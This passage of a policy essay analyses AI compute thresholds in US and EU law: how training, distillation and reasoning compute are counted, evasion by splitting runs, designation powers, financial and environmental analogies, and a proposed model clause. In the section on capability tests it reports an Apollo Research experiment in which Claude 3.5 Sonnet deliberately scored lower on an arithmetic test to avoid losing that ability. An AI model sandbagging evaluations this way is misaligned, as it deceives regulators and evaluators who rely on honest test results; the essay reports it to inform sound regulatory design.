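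The compute laws count these later operations, but give each one the same weight as a pre-training operation. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started with a tenth of the compute used in pre-training would catch up in four to seven months. Its growth would then have to slow because developers would run short of chips.

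The training compute count leaves out compute spent when someone uses the model. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a short answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as many operations and may be much better, but the training compute stays the same. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. These figures illustrate the possible size of the gap, which Ansari does not measure.

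Tools also widen the gap. A model that can search the web and run code can do things it could not do alone, and a developer can add these tools without further training.

### Compute as a first filter

Critics of compute thresholds disagree about how much a better number would help. Hyperdimensional argues that a fixed threshold covers more small companies as compute gets cheaper, but that raising it to spare them would miss efficient models that can do what a large model did a year or two earlier. Ansari cites a stronger objection from the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

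In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) feared that laws built around ever-larger pre-training runs would become less effective just as new methods spread frontier abilities to more companies. At the time, the leading laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. Compute has remained more important than that disappointment suggested. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a shortage of compute as a severe handicap for Chinese developers and makers of open models. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

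However, that comparison is between companies, and a large budget covers thousands of experiments as well as the final run. It is therefore stronger evidence that compute can be used to identify which companies to watch than which models are dangerous.

Defenders of the thresholds mostly accept the criticism and make a more limited claim. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the thresholds one of the best available ways to flag potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler argued similarly for using compute as a first filter.

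This reply deals well with harmless models above the threshold, since a regulator can examine and clear them. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because the regulator never examines them. A threshold that decides which models get further checks therefore needs some way to bring in those it has missed.

Lawmakers could try to fix the measure. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty with a limit of 10²³ operations for post-training and a separate limit of 10²⁴ for training as a whole. MIRI wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, so it set both limits far below the compute used to train current frontier models. R1-Zero's reasoning training used about 6.6 × 10²³ operations, more than six times the proposed post-training limit.

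A separate limit for post-training gives more weight to the operations that now add most capability. It also gives developers a new boundary to argue about, because they could label the last part of pre-training as post-training, or the reverse.

A threshold on the compute used to run a model would be much easier to evade by splitting than one on training compute. A developer who splits a training run and keeps the parts separate loses capability, but questions to a finished model are already separate, so a customer could easily divide a million of them among many accounts. Ansari notes that identity checks designed for a few large, long-running training jobs would have to handle huge numbers of small, often automated requests.

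### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

There is a case for lowering the threshold if the compute needed for a dangerous model is falling, and for raising it if the largest models are growing. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues advised the European Commission in 2025 to raise the AI Act's figure from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and to review it periodically. More models had already passed 10²⁵ than the 10 to 20 they wanted the threshold to cover.

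In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for American law. It based the scope of its framework on its understanding of how much training potentially dangerous models need, and said that amount might fall over time. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. McCandlish later argued more specifically that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone would miss capable models.

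When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, David Sacks wrote in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St. that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". After *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation with compulsory risk assessments and outside evaluators inside the laboratories, Sacks repeated his objection about the cost to smaller firms on November 30, according to EconoTimes.

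If compute is the only test, Sacks is probably right that the threshold will eventually cover start-ups. On the estimates that Erben and colleagues cite, the cost of 10²⁵ operations would fall from $7 million to about $1.6 million in five years, which many start-ups could afford.

But Anthropic's June framework has a second test. A developer is covered only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the leaked draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the final bill keeps both tests, most start-ups would be exempt no matter how much compute they used.

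Four invented developers show how the choices differ:

| Developer | 10²⁵ alone | 10²⁶ alone | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue, $60 million in research spending and a model of 2 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Laboratory with $5 billion in revenue and a largest model of 8 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Laboratory with $5 billion in revenue and a largest model of 9 × 10²⁴ | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
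| Laboratory with $5 billion in revenue and a model of 10²⁷ | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The disagreement is partly about what the threshold is for. A regulator who wants to concentrate on the most advanced models should raise it as those models grow. One who worries about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, should lower it as that ability becomes cheaper to train, even if the models that have the ability are far behind the most advanced ones. The FRONTIER Act fits the first aim, since it would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.

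The two sides also measure the frontier differently. Sacks puts leading models at about 10²⁷, which makes a threshold of 10²⁵ look a hundred times too low. But if McCandlish is right that models below 10²⁶ have advanced the frontier, that threshold is within a factor of ten of some models that matter. Both could be true, because an efficiently trained model can be capable with less compute than the largest run uses.

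### Designation below the EU threshold

Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results, and the model's reach. The Act presumes a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The provider of a designated model has the same duties as the provider of a model above the threshold, and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

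This weakens the case for staying at 9 × 10²⁴. A provider that distils a large model into a small one, or publishes its synthetic data to keep the data's compute out of the total, still has a model that performs well on tests and has many users. The Commission doesn't have to show that the provider was trying to avoid the threshold. It could also designate the model Cedar produced at the end of the chain of modifiers, although it would have to decide which firm was the provider.

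As of early December 2026, no model below the threshold was publicly known to have been designated. The power to designate such models may deter some providers even if it is never used, but its effect depends on how likely they think designation is. Designation corrects a model's classification without penalizing the provider, so in the builder's calculation, staying below the threshold is still worthwhile unless the chance of designation is at least 85%.

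Caputo doubted that the AI Office could examine every general-purpose model and expected it to rely on a general sense of which companies led the field. The 10²⁵ presumption would then matter more in practice than its wording suggests, because it would give officials an actual cutoff. Officials relying on their general sense of the field would notice a new model from OpenAI, whatever its size, but might miss an unexpectedly capable one from a company they weren't watching.

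### The hotel in Vienna's historic centre

European environmental law goes further and requires officials to examine some small cases. The company WertInvest planned to redevelop a hotel site in Vienna's historic centre, a UNESCO World Heritage Site. The project covered about 1.55 hectares and had about 89,000 square metres of floor space. Austrian law required an environmental assessment for urban development only if a project covered at least 15 hectares and had more than 150,000 square metres of floor space.

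In WertInvest Hotelbetrieb (C-575/21), decided in May 2023, the Court of Justice held that the EU directive did not allow Austria to screen out urban projects by size alone. Nobody had split the project in question, which was far below the land threshold but in a place where a tall building could do unusual harm. Thresholds as high as Austria's would exempt most projects in a city before anyone considered their location. An authority therefore had to examine the particular project before granting planning permission.

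A developer gains less from splitting a project under such a rule. Two halves of an estate beside a protected wetland could each need a decision, even if each covered only a few hectares. The authority would have to consider the location and the combined effects before deciding that no assessment was necessary. This creates more work for officials and for people with small, harmless projects in sensitive places.

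The ruling interprets a directive that tells governments to consider a project's location and other characteristics, so it does not make the AI Act's threshold unlawful. But it does show that the Act lacks a similarly enforceable duty. Objectors can ask a court to enforce the duty to screen a building project, while an outsider would have difficulty forcing the Commission to look at models below 10²⁵, even though it may do so.

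AI regulation has a rough equivalent of a sensitive location. President Biden's executive order set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where the possible harm was greater. To escape the lower threshold, a developer would have to divide a model into far smaller parts or dispute what counted as mainly biological data.

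### Large financial firms and the MetLife ruling

The United States has more than a decade of experience designating companies that a size rule does not cover. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. Congress later raised that threshold. The act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council can place an insurer or other non-bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure could threaten the financial system.

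Congress expected companies to reorganise to avoid supervision. The Act lets the council extend supervision to the financial activities of a company that has organised itself to evade it. The Act also kept supervision in place for certain large banks that had taken rescue money in 2008 and 2009, even if they gave up their banking business.

The council used its main power four times, for AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation for two main reasons. The council had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but had not done so for MetLife. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018.

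GE Capital sold more than half its assets, and the council released it in 2016. AIG followed in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no non-bank designated. In January 2016, before it won in court, MetLife announced that it would separate much of its American retail business, citing the prospect of stricter capital rules. These companies really became smaller or simpler, so designation changed their behaviour more than one would infer from the final count of zero, though they may have had other reasons to sell.

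The Commission would also have to give careful reasons, since a provider could challenge its designation in the EU courts. Following the annex's criteria and recording the evidence on each would help. Speed is a harder problem. The council took 17 months to decide on MetLife after telling the company in July 2013 that it was under consideration. Seferis and Fist assume that a new AI model is out of date after about 18 months, so by the end of such a slow process, the model would often no longer matter.

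### Triggers based on the developer

A law can attach its duties to a company's size instead of a model's. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind suggest this as one way to avoid defining each kind of training compute. Almost any such rule would cover Google DeepMind's own models, though its parent company could afford to comply more easily than most companies.

If a company is covered because it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, it gains nothing by dividing a training run or distilling a large model into a small one, because the budget already includes all the experiments, failed runs and parent models. To avoid coverage, it would have to split into separate companies, and an affiliate rule like SB 53's would count those companies together. Anthropic's definition of a covered developer does not mention affiliates, so under a literal reading two sister companies that each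 earned $450 million and spent little on research could both be exempt.

Spending on a single model is a weaker trigger than a company's total spending. The original New York bill covered only models whose compute cost more than $100 million. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been exempt, because it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to the note that Willison quoted. A company can also lower one model's figure by charging shared work to another, which doesn't change its total spending.

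Anthropic's framework covers only developers that meet both a size condition and a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The rich laboratory in the table whose largest model used 9 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore still be exempt. But once a laboratory has crossed 10²⁵ with one model, its regular risk reports would have to discuss capabilities across all the models it offers to outside users, and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It could not omit a distilled model from those reports on the grounds that the model used less compute.

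If either condition were enough, the rich laboratory would be covered even if it had no large model. The start-up with a model trained using 2 × 10²⁵ operations would also be covered, which is what Sacks objects to. A law could instead cover companies by size alone, without considering compute. It would miss a frugal developer with a dangerous model, and it might put heavy duties on a large company that spends its research budget on harmless models.

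Companies also have some leeway in how they report spending. Many use the same chips to serve customers by day and run experiments by night, so a company near the $1 billion threshold could attribute more of the chips' cost to serving customers. Accountants already check similar divisions for tax purposes, so auditors would have more existing practice to draw on than they would for a new measure such as FLOP. As with air pollution permits, though, someone has to inspect the records.

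### Tests of what a model can do

The most direct trigger is the ability the lawmaker fears. A regulator could require stricter safeguards for any model that gives real help with a biological weapon or can break into a defended computer network, whatever its size or training. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense than one based on training.

Splitting a training run would then be pointless, since the test measures only the finished product. But a developer could still divide that product, either by submitting a model without the tools that make it dangerous and selling the tools separately, or by building a service from several specialised models that each stay below the limit. The regulator would have to test the whole system that customers can use, with a realistic amount of thinking time.

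Developers can also influence the score. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on for it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A capability threshold gives developers a reason to want a low score, which they can get honestly by removing an ability or dishonestly by hiding it. Careless testing also produces low scores, because a model often does badly until someone finds the right way to question it.

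A model may underperform on a test even if its developer doesn't want it to. In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, gave several models an arithmetic test and let them read a document stating that the developers would remove a model's arithmetic ability if it scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when a high score had no such consequence. Apollo built the situation to see whether this could happen, so the result does not show how common it is. But the set-up closely resembled a legal capability threshold, with a fixed score and an unwelcome consequence above it.

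Evaluators can look for such behaviour by training the model further on the tested task or by comparing its score with those of similar models. To do this, they need more access than an ordinary customer has, and they need to be independent of the developer. Hashim quotes a lawyer who warned that, under Anthropic's leaked draft, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had recognised the danger of "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

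A capability test also comes later than a compute estimate, which a developer can make before training starts. By the time of the test, someone may already have stolen the weights. And a regulator can't run expensive tests on every model, so it needs a cheaper way to decide which ones to test. Compute remains an obvious choice for that, provided that officials can also call in a model for testing because of its performance, its users or the size of its developer.

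## Which rules would work for training compute

How well rules against splitting work depends partly on conditions outside the rules. Judges could see what connected two building sites, banks reported their customers' cash, and a parish council sued over the bridge at Ashchurch. Remedies often did some good even when they came late. The government had to cut back rules that hurt too many honest people, as it did with the IRS's seizures. Training compute meets only some of these conditions, so only some of the rules would work well for it.

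### Five conditions for borrowing a rule

The first condition is a visible link between the parts. Model weights provide one, because nobody can continue another developer's training without a copy of them. A trillion parameters at two bytes each fill about two terabytes, and a transfer of that size could show up in the cloud records that Seferis and Fist describe, which include how much data enters and leaves a customer's machines. But a visible link doesn't reveal how much training came before. Curl (2025) points out in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that Alibaba has not disclosed the compute behind its openly released Qwen models, so a company that builds on Qwen may not know the total, and the regulator may not either. The link is weaker in distillation, where only outputs pass from one model to the other.

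In AI regulation, no third party yet reports on developers the way banks report on their customers. Ansari found that three jurisdictions rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical check for distillation or for training spread across reporting boundaries. Cloud companies could do this reporting, but Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act lets the EU demand their data. Seferis and Fist think these companies might share some information before any law requires it.

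Even that would fail if developers could train frontier models across many small sites. Experiments that Seferis and Fist cite needed about 500 times less communication than standard training, but they used only four servers of eight chips each and trained models of no more than a billion parameters. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the worry about decentralised training is misplaced, given the cost of training a frontier model.

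Someone must also be able to challenge a split. Neighbours can't see a training run, so the task would fall mainly to the regulator, helped by employees and perhaps rivals. The small number of developers makes this easier. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁵ operations and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10²⁴. The numbers have grown since, but a regulator could still identify most of these developers. California's officials have less room to respond to what they find, because the legislature removed a provision of SB 53 that let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The provision was removed to address opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis.

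The rules are weakest when they rely on late remedies, because a regulator can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The duties therefore have to start before release, and preferably before training. Erben and colleagues suggest a first notice when a developer commits its chips, typically three or four weeks before training starts, and further notices after training and when the model is final. Developers usually settle a model's design one to three months ahead, so a regulator that hears of a plan early has some time to ask about it. Continuous training has no single starting point, so Erben and colleagues would require notice when the developer commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

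Whether a rule would hurt honest people depends on who has to comply with it. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and models. That is small compared with the roughly $7 million that 10²⁵ operations cost, but it could be a large part of a university group's budget. People who modify models also far outnumber those who train large ones. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. A rule that gave everyone who modifies a model the duties of a frontier developer would be unworkable.

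### A model clause

The clause below is an example for a law that already has a compute threshold. It relies on tracing model weights and ties between companies because a regulator can establish those, and it is meant to leave small contributors alone.

1. **Inherited compute.** A model's total includes the training behind any weights it reuses, whoever did that training. A developer that builds on an outsider's weights has duties only if the training added since the original model, or since the last version that someone assessed, exceeds 15%. Its own share must also be at least 1% of the threshold.
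2. **Affiliates and partners.** Companies under common control count as one developer, and so do parties that agree to train a model together. They name one coordinator to carry out the duties.
3. **Linked runs.** If a developer starts several runs within two years, the law presumes that they are one run when one model learns from another's outputs or when the models will work together in one product. Runs below 1% of the threshold don't count.
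4. **Avoidance.** If a developer divides training mainly to avoid the duties, the regulator applies the law as if the developer had not divided it. The regulator can demand records once it has reasonable grounds for suspicion.
5. **Rulings and rebuttal.** A developer can describe a planned run and get a binding answer within 30 days. It can rebut the presumption in part 3 by showing that the runs added little to each other's results. If it disclosed its plan and made an honest mistake, the regulator corrects the mistake without a fine.

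Most of the ideas are old, but the combination and several of the numbers are not:

| Part | Existing basis | Author's synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inherited compute | The EU guidelines count reused weights; Pistillo and Villalobos propose the 15% figure | Using 15% to decide which modifier has duties; the 1% floor |
| 2. Affiliates and partners | SB 53's affiliates, American shareholder groups and the EU's consortium coordinators | Using all three to add up compute |
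| 3. Linked runs | The air-permit presumption and the tax-treaty rule on split contracts | The two-year period, the two kinds of link and the 1% floor |
| 4. Avoidance | Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act | Applying it to training compute |
| 5. Rulings and rebuttal | Informal merger rulings and the AI Act's rebuttable presumption | The 30-day limit and the protection for disclosed mistakes |

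The two-year period is longer than the roughly 18 months that Seferis and Fist treat as the most a developer would want to spend training a new model. A developer could wait out the two years, but by then rivals would probably have overtaken the parent model it was building on. The 1% floor matches the size at which Seferis and Fist suggest cloud companies start adding up a customer's jobs. For a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the floor is 10²³, which costs about $70,000 at the price Erben and colleagues cite.

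A ruling should stay valid for the run it covers even if the regulator later changes its counting rules. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that uses a training technique outside the current definition of cumulative compute and plans its release accordingly. If the definition changes during training, the provider has to reconsider the whole plan. The regulator would still need the power to cancel a ruling if the provider had left out an important fact.

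### Six cases

| Case | What the clause does | Who might face duties unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| One developer trains a model in stages | Part 1 adds the stages together | A developer that keeps updating an old, modest model |
| A subsidiary does half the training | Part 2 treats the companies as one | Few, since the group can choose which company carries out the duties |
| Two unrelated firms agree to train one model | Part 2 treats the firms as one | Universities that pool their computers |
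| A student model learns from another firm's model | The student escapes, unless the firms worked together (parts 2 and 3) | Nobody, because the clause leaves strangers out |
| Independent firms modify open weights in turn | Part 1 gives duties to each firm that takes the added training past 15% | A firm that passes 15% after others did most of the work |
| A developer builds a small model for efficiency | The model escapes | Nobody |

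Staged training is the easiest case because the same developer has all the records. The subsidiary case is nearly as easy. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law applies to anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, so it may already cover a parent company that orders both halves of the training. Part 2 would remove the need to argue about what "initiated" means.

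For the two unrelated firms, part 1 would cover the model even without proof of an agreement, because the first firm's compute counts toward the second firm's total. But the duties would start only with the second firm's training, and the first firm might already have released the weights. If the regulator can show that the firms had agreed on the whole plan, part 2 makes them responsible before the first half of the training begins.

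Several firms that modify a model in turn could together pass the 15% limit, even if each adds only a little compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 15% is 4.5 × 10²⁴. With a threshold of 10²⁵, each firm stays below the floor only if it adds less than 10²³, so it would take more than 45 such firms to pass the limit. Unconnected firms might do that by accident over several years, but it would be an awkward way to develop a model deliberately. The firm that takes the total past 15% may have done little of the work. That is unfair to the firm, but it is also the only one that can assess the model it is about to release.

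None of the six cases requires part 4, the general rule against avoidance. It covers plans designed to escape the other parts, such as a company training a parent model and deliberately waiting 25 months to distil it. Avoidance is hard to prove in tax and merger law, so a regulator should expect to use part 4 rarely.

A student model distilled from an unrelated developer's teacher model escapes the threshold because the student's developer may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher. The teacher's owner is better placed to notice the distillation. If it sells access to the model, it has a record of each customer's queries and a commercial reason to object when a rival copies the model's abilities. A law could require it to report customers who collect outputs on a very large scale, much as banks report large cash transactions. That would not help when the teacher's weights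 are public and the student's developer runs the teacher on its own machines.

A rule against splitting would not cover the efficient small model, because its developer has not split anything. An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have covered it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft applied to any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The threshold would have stayed at the same level of ability as training methods improved. But developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training, and the final bill used compute and cost instead.

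Transformer argues that user numbers and "demonstrated impact" track a model's performance less well than compute does, and that a regulator can measure many such alternatives only after release. That is too late for a model with open weights, so the clause needs a separate power that lets officials designate models below the threshold before release.

### How much further training should count

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model better. They used published measurements of test loss, which is a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. In their formula, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measured loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they required a fall of 2%. The compute needed for that, as a multiple of the original, is

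0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. By the same formula, a modifier can reduce the loss by about 4% before exceeding the EU's one-third allowance and becoming a provider.

One proposal would count further training towards the threshold once it passes 15% of the original training compute and, unlike the EU's one-third rule, would add together several smaller rounds of further training. Its recommendations for the US applied to President Biden's executive order, which has been revoked, so adopting them would now require a new law.

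The 15% figure is weak mainly because it describes ordinary training on more text. The paper mentions a method that greatly improved results on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The large improvement from GPT-4o to o1 probably also took less than 15%. Part 1 therefore uses the 15% limit only for outsiders who build on someone else's weights. A developer has to count all further training of its own models.

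SB 1047 used fixed amounts instead. A developer that fine-tuned a model the bill already covered would have been responsible for a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The cost condition would have protected almost every university. But the bill would apparently not have covered a developer that trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and then crossed that threshold through fine-tuning. Staged training of this kind is what a threshold most needs to cover.

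### Proposals for distillation and reasoning

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two ways to deal with distillation. A law could cover every student model whose teacher model was above the threshold, even if the teacher's developer never released it. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for student models, to 10²⁴ operations in the EU. Curl suggests that California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's, but accepts that officials may struggle to trace it.

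Covering every model distilled from a large teacher model would close the gap more fully, but would reach some very small developers. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a team of six built Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. With the tenfold reduction, regulators would not need to identify a teacher's exact compute, but the figure comes from the high end of Pistillo and Villalobos's evidence. In one set of experiments they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. A reduction of that size would put the EU threshold for distilled models at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

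They propose another discount for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. Experiments with this technique saved between 20% and 76% of the compute, so the proposal would halve the threshold for expanded models or cut it to a fifth. Together, these discounts would give the law a different threshold for every technique, though each may be reasonable on its own. Erben and colleagues warn against writing many technique-specific rules, because new methods can appear in less than a year.

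The hardest proposal to apply would count the compute that a model uses to answer a question. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any unusually large amount into an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that using a thousand times the efficient amount per answer is equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would count as 10²⁶. The conversion rate is different for mathematics and coding, and they acknowledge that regulators would have to monitor hundreds of models. Customers can also often choose how long a model reasons, so a model could cross the threshold when a customer changes a setting. Erben and colleagues leave this compute out of the total because it is used after training.

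### Limits on hardware speed

Some proposals for international agreements limit computing speed as well as total compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One, by Miotti, would license or monitor both training above 10²⁵ operations and hardware faster than 10¹⁷ operations per second. Hardware just below that speed would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a developer would gain little by dividing the work into stages.

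But 10¹⁷ operations per second is the peak speed of only about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and many universities and ordinary companies may have that many. Another proposal in the comparison, by Aguirre, sets the limit ten times higher, which would exempt more of them, but hardware just below that limit could reach 10²⁵ operations in about four months. A developer could also divide its chips among several sites, so the regulator would need an aggregation rule for sites too.

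### Costs for universities and open-source developers

California limited the burden on small developers with a revenue test. The legislature first set the threshold at $100 million to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis, and then raised it to $500 million. If the clause wrongly treated a university as a frontier developer, the university would therefore have only a small developer's lighter duties in California, but it could face the full set under the EU's rules.

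A revenue test doesn't protect large companies outside the AI industry. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and the state counted all the training behind the model, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. Curl would still count all the training but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft. The legislature would have to make that change. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so the 15% limit would probably spare Airbnb without requiring anyone to define a substantial AI business.

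Part 1 works only if each modifier knows how much compute has already been used to train the model. A licence could require developers to pass on that figure, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that extra contract terms could put at risk an open-source model's exemption from some AI Act duties, which applies only if people can freely use, modify and distribute the model. It would be safer for the law itself to require disclosure. The first developer could then publish one number with the weights, and each modifier above the floor would add its own.

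Part 1 might also discourage useful research, a risk that Erben and colleagues see in compute thresholds generally. Merging adds more compute than ability, so a research group that merged several open models could cross the threshold with a fairly weak model. The clause would exempt the group if its own training was below the floor, but not if it had trained the merged models itself. In that case, the group would have to ask for a ruling or use test results to show that the model posed little risk.

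Exempting research altogether would be simpler, but companies could misuse the exemption. Yew and colleagues note that the AI Act already exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and that this exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. They expect some of that research to end up in products. For example, a company could train a large parent model as research and sell only a small student model. An exemption based on the amount of training is harder to misuse than one based on whether the developer calls the work research.

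Neither exemption would help universities that pool their computers to train a model above the threshold. Part 2 at least limits the burden to one coordinator, but that coordinator could still owe several hundred thousand euros. A government that wants universities to build such models could pay for the assessment or have a public body carry it out.
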